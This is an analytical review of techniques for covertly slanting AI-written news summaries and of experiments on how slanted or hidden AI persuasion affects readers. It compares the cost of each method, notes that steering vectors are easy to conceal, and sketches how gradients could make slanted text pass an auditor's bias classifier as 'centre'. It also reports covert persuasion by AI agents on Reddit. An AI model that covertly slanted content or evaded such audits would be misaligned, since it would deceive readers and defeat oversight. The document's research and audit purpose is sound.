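Suppose that, on ordinary text, a classifier correctly labels 75 percent of right-leaning summaries and wrongly labels 12.5 percent of the others as right-leaning. Steering then raises the share of summaries it labels right-leaning from 30 to 60 percent. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the true share would have risen from 28 to 76 percent. But if steering raised the false alarm rate to 50 percent and left the detection rate at 75 percent, the classifier would still label 60 percent of summaries right-leaning when the true share was only 40 percent.

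A second classifier is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. All seven news collections in Volf and Simko's survey take their labels from AllSides, and two share thousands of articles with Baly and colleagues' collection. Classifiers trained on any of these may have learned the same shortcuts. A classifier trained on party platforms would be a more independent check, although it would probably be less accurate on news.

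The score can also understate a change. In Cao and Wang's main experiment, judges noticed a difference in slant much more often with the gradient than with ranking, even though the two methods' scores were nearly equal. An operator or auditor who looked only at the classifier's score would have missed this difference.

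## Other ways to slant text, compared

Any chatbot user can ask for a summary with a conservative or liberal slant by typing one sentence, without access to the model's weights. P3SUM's tests used chat models from 2023, so they don't show whether a gradient would still add anything to a plain request with newer models.

### Asking for a slant

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 news articles from Baly and colleagues' AllSides collection, split equally between left, centre and right. Each model summarised every article in about 100 tokens under four prompts, which asked for a faithful, a centrist, a left-leaning and a right-leaning summary. The prompts included three sample texts to illustrate the framings. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then labelled all the summaries. The table shows how often the summaries got the label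 their prompt asked for.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4% | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Phi 4 mini | 17.4% | 90.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 91.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

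The last four are small open-weight models, and none reached 20 percent on the right. When a summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it centre, and rarely the opposite slant. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training pushes models towards cautious, centrist wording and that Grok 4 did better because its guardrails are looser. Their experiment can't confirm this, since the models differ in many other ways.

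The scores depend on a single judge, Gemini, and no human readers checked its labels. In a separate test, the nine models labelled 12,000 AllSides articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at only 48.0 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent. Gemini agreed with AllSides about 47 percent of the time and, like the other commercial models, used the centre label too often. Overusing that label raises the figures in the centre column and lowers those in the other two, so some of the small models' "centrist" summaries may have been mildly conservative.

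The differences between Gemini's labels and those from AllSides also explain the poor results for faithful summaries. Grok 4 scored best, with 44.2 percent of its faithful summaries getting the article's AllSides label. But Gemini, the judge, gives the AllSides label to only 47 percent of the articles themselves, so even a perfect summariser would probably not score much higher. The left and right columns are more trustworthy because a summary written to be partisan is easier to label than an ordinary news article.

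Producing a slant and recognising one seem to be separate abilities. Ministral 3 was no better than chance at labelling the slant of articles, yet it wrote left-leaning summaries more successfully than Gemini did.

Earlier models showed the same gap between left and right. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, write 56,700 news articles based on summaries of 2,100 real ones. They prompted for a left-wing version, a right-wing version and one with no stated side. Two trained classifiers and a group of language models scored the results. By both measures, most chat models moved clearly left when asked, but when asked for right-wing articles they mostly produced ones near the centre. Base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions, did not respond consistently to either request.

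A prompt gives only coarse control over the strength of the slant. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) uses 12 written personas at three levels of intensity, from moderate ones in hedged language to hardline ones in absolute terms. By comparison, λ can take any value. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) gave ChatGPT numerical weights for making an article engaging and for limiting its polarisation, but the output stayed much the same whatever the weights.

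They also found that an operator can slant news without asking the model for a slant. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini to make *New York Times* articles more engaging, the rewrites were more polarised on average, and the articles that gained the most in engagement also gained the most in polarisation.

### Adding a fixed direction

Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B for activation steering. For each of the model's 32 layers, Tam recorded the internal values that each tweet produced and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the author's party from those values. When given one tweet from each party, the layer 18 probe scored the Republican one as more Republican about 94 percent of the time.

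This is closely related to classifier guidance. A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where h is the list of 4,096 internal values, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns s into P, the probability of "Republican", and the gradient is:

∇ log P = (1 − P) · w

The gradient points along w for every text, because the factor 1 − P changes only its length. Steering along w is therefore classifier guidance with the simplest possible classifier, and the operator needs to compute the direction only once. A larger classifier's gradient changes direction with the draft, which can make it more precise but requires a new calculation at every step.

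Tam steered the model left and right on 150 prompts by shifting the values at layer 18 by 15 to 30 percent of their overall size. Asked to continue "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about "a more equitable and effective way" to provide healthcare when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Even at the weakest setting, the rightward text attributed a forecast of a 20–30 percent tax increase to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, but Tam could not trace the words to him. Other outputs attributed invented statements to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. The model often chose a real person who might plausibly have held the view, which makes the invention harder to catch than an absurd one.

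Pushing the model left or right also changed its answers to some prompts with no political content. When asked for the best places to move to in the United States, it suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice about cars and home energy hardly changed.

Tam gives examples but no success rate, and the examples are mixed. In two of the five published political prompts, pushing the model rightward did not produce a conservative position. On repealing Obamacare, for instance, the model cited three medical charities that opposed repeal. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text. Without it, the model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care".

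Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report success rates for steering political speech in the same family of model, in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They measured how much steering increased the share of 50 outputs that had the intended slant. The gain was 12 percentage points with an ordinary linear probe, 20 with the difference between the average internal values for the two kinds of text, and 36 with a version of the second method that first amplified the most informative features. The successful outputs averaged only between 5.4 and 6.1 for relevance to the topic, on a scale from 0 to 10.

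Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B using 1,280 sample texts for each side. They shifted a quarter of its attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words. In English, this moved the model's answers to the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 propositions, the intended way for all 11 wordings they tried. The English steering directions also worked in other languages, but sometimes made many more answers unusable. In Turkish, steering left raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8. The study measured agreement with stated propositions, which is very different from framing a news story.

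The same technique can reduce a slant. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) report that it cut social bias by about half and economic bias by up to 30 percent in two seven-billion-parameter models. However, their main measure counts words from short lists. "Growth", "competition" and "innovation" count as right-leaning, and "regulation" and "inequality" as left-leaning. A one-sided article that avoids every listed word would score zero and pass as unbiased.

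### Steering vectors against prompts

None of these studies compares steering against prompting for slanted news. The nearest evidence is in *Beyond Multiple Choice* by Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025). They tested 13 open-weight models by controlling the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of their summaries, some of which were of news articles. They computed each steering vector from only 100 contrasting samples.

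With the smallest Llama model, the vector had a stronger effect than the prompt. The average sentiment of the model's news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism and 0.79 with a strong vector. In larger models, the two methods were about equal. Using both gave the most control. In one 12-billion-parameter model, a vector with a strength of 0.5 combined with a prompt had the same effect as the vector alone at 1.5.

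Prompts barely affected the quality of the summaries, but strong vectors damaged it. The model first invented facts that suited the target, then at higher strengths repeated words associated with that target. It invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability. Slant, like sentiment, depends on content, so it probably carries the same risk, as Tam's invented quotations also suggest. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found a similar limit across 50 behaviours, with the expression of a trait rising and then falling as the steering grew stronger.

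Prompts also seem better suited to detailed targets. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), vectors sometimes matched prompts on the broadest targets but fell further behind as the targets became more specific. If that holds for politics, a vector could make a model sound generally conservative but would work poorly for an editorial line that is conservative on tax and liberal on immigration.

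In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer an explanation. A prompt changes a model's internal values strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. When the researchers trained a small model to imitate the pattern, steering improved and compared well with prompting on two benchmarks.

### Choosing among drafts

Ranking several drafts uses a classifier without needing its gradient, so it works even with a commercial chatbot.

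If each draft has a probability p of getting the wanted label, the chance that at least one of n drafts gets it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Llama 3.1's 7 percent for right-leaning summaries would rise to 52 percent with ten drafts and 97 percent with fifty. Grok 4's 83 percent would rise to 97 percent with two drafts. These figures are optimistic, because drafts of the same article resemble each other and some articles contain little that a conservative summary could emphasise.

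Ranking chooses among drafts the generator produced without steering, whereas gradients can push the text away from what the generator would normally produce. Ranking can still select a draft that the classifier scored too highly by mistake, and this becomes more likely as the number of drafts grows.

### Training the slant into a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen texts until their slant becomes its default. Researchers had used it to produce biased news by 2020. Fine-tuning does not always require access to the model's weights. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to turn GPT-3.5 into "RightWingGPT". After training on 31,848 snippets totaling 6.8 million tokens, the model scored further to the right on four political questionnaires.

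Suitable training text is easy to make. *PoliTune* (2024) uses a large Llama model to turn social media posts into instructions and ideologically matching answers. It then trains the target model with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights instead of changing all the old ones.

Cheng and colleagues applied fine-tuning to news. They collected 5,656 events from AllSides, each with opening paragraphs from a left, a centre and a right outlet. They trained Llama 3 8B to turn the centre paragraph into something like the left one, then trained it further to prefer the left paragraph to the right one. On 534 test articles, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the rewritten text an average of 1.29 points further left than the original. A second version, which gave equal weight to left-leaning and right-leaning preferences in the later training, moved the average score by only 0.16 points.

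Cheng and colleagues conclude that a publisher could reach any level of slant by adjusting those weights, but they tested only one setting for political direction. Their method also needs a new training run for each setting, whereas an operator using classifier guidance can change λ from one article to the next.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward, can use a bias classifier to supply the reward. *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to make GPT-2 less partisan. The method is closer to PPLM than to ordinary training because it leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and adjusts its internal values in 15 small steps as it generates text, with a KL penalty to keep the text close to normal.

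The reward equals −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for whichever side it rates more likely. It is highest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each side 50 percent, and falls to 0.05 when one side reaches 95 percent. If an operator replaced this reward with the log probability of "conservative", the same program would make the text more partisan.

Bias fell much more by the classifiers' measures than by readers' ratings. One measure, based on a second classifier trained on the same news collection, fell by 74 percent. When Liu, Jia and colleagues asked 170 people to rate passages from 1 (extremely unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased), the average fell only from 4.72 to 4.25. The readers found the adjusted text easier to read, although its perplexity had more than doubled. The models used to measure perplexity were trained on GPT-2's unadjusted output, so they would have given worse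 scores to text that departed from it, even if the change was an improvement.

### The routes side by side

The table compares what each route demands of an operator with the most relevant result for political text.

| Route | Access needed | Data for the slant | Computing per text | Change to the weights | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any chatbot | None, or a few examples | One draft | None | 95% left and 83% right for Grok 4, with a language model as judge (Kennedy and colleagues) |
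| Ranking drafts | Any chatbot and any classifier | Labelled texts for the classifier | Several drafts, each scored | None | People noticed and correctly labelled 13% of headline pairs (Cao and Wang) |
| Activation steering | The generator's weights | From about a thousand labelled texts per side | Barely more than one draft | None | Up to 36 points more output with the intended slant (Zhao and colleagues) |
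| Classifier guidance | Weights of both generator and classifier | Labelled texts for the classifier | Repeated forward and backward passes | None | People noticed and correctly labelled 23% of headline pairs (Cao and Wang) |
| Reinforced calibration | Weights of both generator and classifier | About 120,000 labelled articles | 1.3 seconds per 100 tokens instead of 0.8 | None | Perceived bias down by 0.47 on a seven-point scale (Liu, Jia and colleagues) |
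| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a paid training service | Thousands of texts | One draft, after training | Permanent | 1.29 points further left, with a language model as judge (Cheng and colleagues) |

The success figures can't be used to rank the routes because they come from different tasks, models and judges. No published study appears to compare all the routes on the same political news. Cao and Wang's headline test came closest, but it left out the easiest route, asking for a slant in the prompt, because BART can't follow such a request.

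Once an operator has a steering vector, using it takes less computation than P3SUM, because it only means adding one list of numbers at one layer for each token, while P3SUM has to run its classifier in every round. Tam's complete set of experiments took more than 50 hours on one high-end graphics card, after more than 1,000 hours of development, but much of that time went on analysing the direction in detail.

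### Where the gradient still has a use

An operator no longer needs classifier guidance to push text easily toward a chosen slant. If Gemini's labels are even roughly right, a short prompt to a commercial model from 2025 does it, more reliably for the left than for the right. Building a gradient system would be wasted effort for most people who want slanted summaries, including those with bad intentions.

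Classifier guidance makes more sense when the generator doesn't follow instructions. Base models barely respond to a requested slant, and small open-weight models seldom produce a right-leaning summary on request. Some operators will want such models anyway, because they are cheap to run and no provider sees the output. But anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the model or compute a steering vector, and would then need far less compute for each text. Guidance is worth the extra compute mainly when the target or its strength changes often, as it does in P3SUM, where each article has its own target label. A researcher who wanted to show readers the same story at ten strengths of slant would have a similar reason to use it.

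Concealment is only a limited reason to choose classifier guidance over other methods. Anyone who reads a prompt asking for conservative framing can tell what the operator intended. Classifier guidance does not change the generator's weights or put the slant in the prompt, but the operator has to run a second neural network and the code that connects it to the generator. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B is just 4,096 numbers, which are much easier to overlook than a second network and its code.

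Gradient steering stands out most for its ability to satisfy one particular classifier. This is a flaw if the aim is a slant that readers would recognise, but it could help an operator pass a known test. The operator could prompt a model for slanted text while using gradients to adjust the wording until an auditor's bias classifier labelled it "centre". This would require the auditor's classifier or a close copy, and the classifier used would have to share the generator's tokenizer. Ranking drafts by their classifier scores would be a cruder way to do the same with a closed model. No published study appears to have tried either method on political news.

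## Experiments on readers

Readers might notice the slant in a summary even if an auditor's classifier missed it. Researchers have mostly run separate experiments on whether readers notice slant and whether it changes their views.

### Spotting a slant

In *Viable Threat on News Reading*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who controls a news aggregator and rewrites its stories to shift readers' politics. They used a bias classifier to score 139,668 articles from 15 American outlets from −42 for the far left to +42 for the far right. They then fine-tuned two small GPT-2 models, one on 85,664 left-leaning articles and the other on 44,004 right-leaning ones. Given the opening of a real story, each model wrote its own version. Another model, GROVER, wrote articles to match a given headline, outlet, date and author. The researchers used the classifier to score the finished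 articles, but did not use its gradients to guide the writing.

Eighty people, 48 of them non-native English speakers, compared pairs of three- or four-sentence excerpts and tried to pick the one written by a person. They wrongly chose the machine's excerpt 49 percent of the time for GPT-2 and 46 percent for GROVER. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

For the test of slant, 24 of the 80 raters received some light training in media bias and read ten generated excerpts each. They could answer "left", "right" or "can't say". They picked a side 92 percent of the time, and their answer matched the classifier's label 63 percent of the time. Among the answers that picked a side, about 68 percent matched, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. These figures support a weaker claim than Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that readers can easily identify the bias. The 92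 percent includes guesses, and the test contained no neutral excerpts, so it did not measure how often the raters would see a slant in ordinary news.

The raters were also looking for bias, which most people reading the news don't do. But they had instructions to ignore factual errors, some of which were large. In one sample, GPT-2 moved a meeting with President Trump from the White House to San Jose. That error alone might have made a reader who knew the story suspicious.

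Cao and Wang's judges did worse with steered headlines. When they saw any difference, they labelled only 54 percent correctly. Longer text probably makes the direction of the slant easier to judge. Gupta and colleagues found that their classifier's scores became more extreme as it processed more of an article, but readers of a summary see only a few sentences.

People's ratings of current chatbots are harder to interpret. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison asked 2,144 Americans to rate ChatGPT's political bias after talking to it about economics. Most of those who had received no information about bias held no strong opinion, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT leaned against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite several studies that found a left-wing slant on American political issues,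 including a 2025 survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall based on users' evaluations of models' answers.

Such ratings partly measure reputation. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people beforehand that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, more people in both parties called the chatbot biased, even though its instructions had not changed. Readers can thus see a slant because someone told them to expect one, and they presumably miss one when an app promises neutral summaries.

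### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The most direct test of hidden political persuasion is a field experiment from November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The first group had a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing this purpose. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

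Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes are spread. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the conversation would move someone in the middle of the range past about 14 percent of the population, and the stealth persuasion would move them past just over 1 percent. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, Kalla puts the effect of the conversation at 21 percentage points and that of the stealth persuasion at 1.

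The smaller effect may be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which is probably too few to distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero.

The average shift of 0.034 could reflect a larger effect on a few users, since someone who used the stealth chatbot only for recipes would never have seen an argument about economic policy. If the policy came up for one user in ten, the shift among those users would be 0.34, about as large as the effect of the open conversation. If it came up for nearly everyone, the arguments hardly worked. The distinction matters little for judging chatbots, because people's habit of talking about other things is part of what protects them, but it matters a great deal for a news summariser, which covers politics every day whether or not the reader brings it up.

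### One conversation with a machine or an expert

The open conversation's effect is in line with other recent results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

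| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To give the debaters as much advantage as possible, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, the debaters could also practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

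The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, but it still shifted people's views by nearly ten points.

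The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at recognising falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The invented studies and quotations that strong steering sometimes produces might therefore persuade about as well as real ones.

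Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among participants who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect of the open conversation in Kalla's experiment faded in the same proportion, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05, not far above the 0.034 from eight weeks of stealth. The comparison is rough, because the stealth effect would presumably fade too, but it shows how much the gap between the two could depend on when researchers measure them.

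People's votes are harder to change than their opinions on policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. A conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot moved supporters of one candidate roughly two to four points towards the other on a 100-point scale. The effect was weaker a month later, and few people changed how they planned to vote. A chatbot that backed the candidate someone already preferred had little effect.

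An operator who chooses the model that slants text most reliably may not get the most persuasive one. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that seven models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Yet in Kennedy and colleagues' test, Grok 4 was the most reliable model at writing left-leaning and right-leaning summaries on request, though the two studies may have used different versions and tasks.

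### Slanted summaries, chatbots and writing assistants

The experiment closest to slanted news is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), in which 2,004 people viewed mock pages of search results on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had an AI summary that took a side, for example by concentrating on harms, and others had no summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but position had no such effect on intentions or policy support.

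That is good evidence that a short text can influence people at least briefly, even without a conversation. It does not show how a politically slanted summary compares with a neutral one of the same article, because the comparison group saw no summary. People using a mock results page also have little reason to look elsewhere, as they might for a topic they cared about.

Accounts of history are another near case, because people read them for information rather than for argument. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that such accounts shifted readers' opinions both when the chatbot answered a neutral question and when researchers had instructed it to take a political side. Readers' responses varied, and PsyPost suggests that information which confirms a belief tends to strengthen it, while opposing information can make people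 defensive. A steered summariser might therefore strengthen sympathetic readers' views more than it changes other readers' minds, which would fit the P3SUM researchers' fear of polarisation.

Fisher and colleagues studied conversations with politically biased chatbots in 2025. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* quotes Fisher as saying that a strong effect appeared after only a few minutes. She also asked what would happen if people used such chatbots for years. The experiment could not test this, because it measured opinions immediately and limited the number of exchanges. Kalla's results over eight weeks give a partial and reassuring answer, but they concern only one economic policy.

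A writing assistant can also influence users through what they write with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to favour one answer. The assistant changed the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and also shifted the views the writers reported in a later survey. Writing a sentence takes more involvement than reading one, so the result transfers poorly to news summaries. It would matter more for a journalist who drafts copy with a steered assistant.

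### What a warning changes

DiGiuseppe and Robison mainly wanted to test whether believing ChatGPT is biased weakens its influence. They recruited people who held at least one economic misconception, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, with instructions to stay truthful, then argued for the view most economists hold over three rounds of conversation.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants received no warning, and another quarter read that AI systems in general may be biased. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group read the same text along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

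Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a five-step scale from 0 to 4. The fall was 23 percent smaller with the plain warning about the opposing party (0.93 points) and 28 percent smaller with the version with Altman (0.86 points). The general notice made no measurable difference. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent with the strongest warning.

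Warned participants stayed engaged. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, so they seem to have resisted by producing counterarguments. A reader of a summary can also counterargue silently, but would have to do so without being prompted by the format.

These results suggest that part of a chatbot's influence comes from people assuming it is neutral, and a covertly steered summariser would rely on that assumption. But about 72 percent of the effect remained even with the strongest warning, so exposing a slanted system would not make it harmless. The experiment also did not test a warning that a system is slanted towards the reader's own side, which might be the warning a partisan reader needs most.

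Other kinds of disclosure have produced mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered British experiment planned for 1,500 adults, found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations meant to weaken conspiracy beliefs, the same kind of notice had no detectable effect, and belief still fell by 9.10 points. The two findings may not conflict, because the estimate in *Just the Facts* was too imprecise to rule out that the notice reduced persuasion by about a quarter, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

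Pointing out manipulation as it happens has reduced persuasion the most. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with an AI agent that tried to push them towards a negative belief. Those who saw its manipulative tactics disclosed on screen during the conversation moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 for those who did not. Two experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson beforehand can also help. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

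The useful warnings were specific about direction, purpose or tactics. Someone writing such a warning for a slanted summary would first have to find the slant, and a missing fact is much harder to point to on a screen than a manipulative phrase.

### The dispute over daily life

Researchers disagree about how far these effects extend beyond paid surveys. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A survey experiment ensures the first step by paying participants. The overall effect in a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by how far it moves them. For instance, a ten-point shift among 2 percent of voters averages 0.2 points across the electorate.

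Sceptics focus on the difficulty of getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade but argues that this first step is the hard part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls laboratory experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for long conversations, probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly and trust the AI by default. Tadepalli adds that real campaigns have had no visible effect, though a shift of a point or so would be hard to see in an election result. Kalla draws the same conclusion from the field experiment, arguing that survey experiments probably overstate the danger because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

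In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, however, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. The sums were tiny, but the money was real, so the effect was more than polite agreement in a questionnaire. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid to, sometimes about politics. Simon reports that Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

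That cost advantage is useful to a campaign but hardly revolutionary. The donation result is also limited, because neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the conditions that made AI most persuasive would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

For now, the evidence on chatbots favours the sceptics. Kalla's is the only one of these experiments to measure both hidden and open persuasion in the same population, and hidden persuasion had almost no effect. Covert field experiments are hard to run, so there is little to compare it with. A previous one, with AI agents on Reddit, ended early, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses those agents' tactics rather than their effect on readers.

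The sceptics' case is weaker for a news summariser. Its users have already opened the app to find out what happened, so the operator does not have to win their attention, and the summary may be the only part they read. To use invented numbers, if 60 percent of voters read steered summaries that moved them by only half a point, the average shift would be 0.3 points, more than in the example with the persuasive chatbot. A popular summariser could plausibly reach that many voters, but nobody has measured well how far readers accept the slant in what they read.

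### Why conversations are weak evidence about summaries

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. A P3SUM summary has at most 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, one summary is too short to have a comparable effect.

In *Just the Facts*, asking the AI to be concise cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 without detectably weakening its persuasive effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did weaken the effect. A summary that selects true and relevant facts for one side might therefore persuade more than its length suggests, while one that only swaps "estate tax" for "death tax" might persuade very little.

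A conversation also lets the AI answer a person's specific objections. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 British participants in which conversations were about 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single written messages. The single messages still had about two-thirds of the conversations' effect, so text can persuade without replying to the reader. But those messages openly argued for a position, whereas a news summary reports events. A summary may leave a reader's opinion of a tax unchanged while making the tax seem more important or its critics more numerous, and asking readers whether they agree with the policy wouldn't measure either change.

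The readers differ too. Kalla's stealth chatbot and DiGiuseppe and Robison's ChatGPT both argued against what people believed, and chatbots in the election experiment had the largest effects when they argued for the opposing side. Many people, by contrast, choose news that suits their views. If a summariser pushed conservative readers slightly further to the right, their views would have less room to shift, but they would also have less reason to object.

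Readers' trust could make summaries more persuasive per word than the conversations were. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing can prepare a reply, and people who expected bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did so. Readers of a supposedly neutral summary have no such warning. Kalla's stealth condition is the best available test of this idea, and there was no sign in it that concealment makes up for a weaker attempt to persuade.

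None of these experiments measured people's opinions after they had read classifier-steered text. Cao and Wang's judges and P3SUM's raters did read such text, but only to label it. The missing experiment would compare the opinions of people who had read summaries of the same articles generated at several values of λ, including zero.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations between two groups, an experiment would need about 13,600 readers in each. Asking readers' opinions beforehand would reduce that to about 7,500 per group if the earlier answers explained 45 percent of the variation in the later ones, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* assumes in planning its own study. A publisher with a popular news app could run that test in a day, whereas an outside researcher would have to recruit and pay 15,000 people for a single comparison.

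## Audits of deployed systems and records of covert campaigns

Outside researchers can collect and measure the text that a news app or chatbot produces, though they can't control what its users read. Their audits have produced conflicting results on whether language models add slant to the news or remove it when nobody has asked for either.

### Slant that nobody is known to have ordered

In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven language models write 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics. For each article, a model received ten invented interview statements from people with names such as Alex and Julia. The mix ranged from nine left-leaning statements and one right-leaning statement to one left-leaning and nine right-leaning. The model had to quote at least one statement and was told not to distort any.

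When the statements were evenly split, only 11 percent of the articles were neutral on average, and most models leaned left more often than right. Between 33 and 38 percent of quotations reversed the speaker's stance, giving a conservative a liberal view or a liberal a conservative one.

The prompt may help explain the low share of neutral articles, because it described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt did not cause the slant, since left, neutral and right articles were not equally common and the proportions varied between models. But the models wrote every article from the same prompt, so this comparison can't show what they would have written without it.

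The reversed quotations are harder to excuse, though some may be simple mix-ups. In a distilled DeepSeek model, 67 percent of the reversals turned a right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one, which suggests a political preference. For GPT-4o the figure was 52 percent, about what you would get by mixing up ten speakers at random. GPT-4o also judged all the articles. Two people agreed with its judgements almost perfectly, but they checked only 150 articles, all written by one model about immigration.

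The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that questionnaires predict the slant of a model's news writing. When GPT-4o had to choose between paired political statements, it picked the left-leaning one 98 percent of the time, but 47 percent of its articles leaned right.

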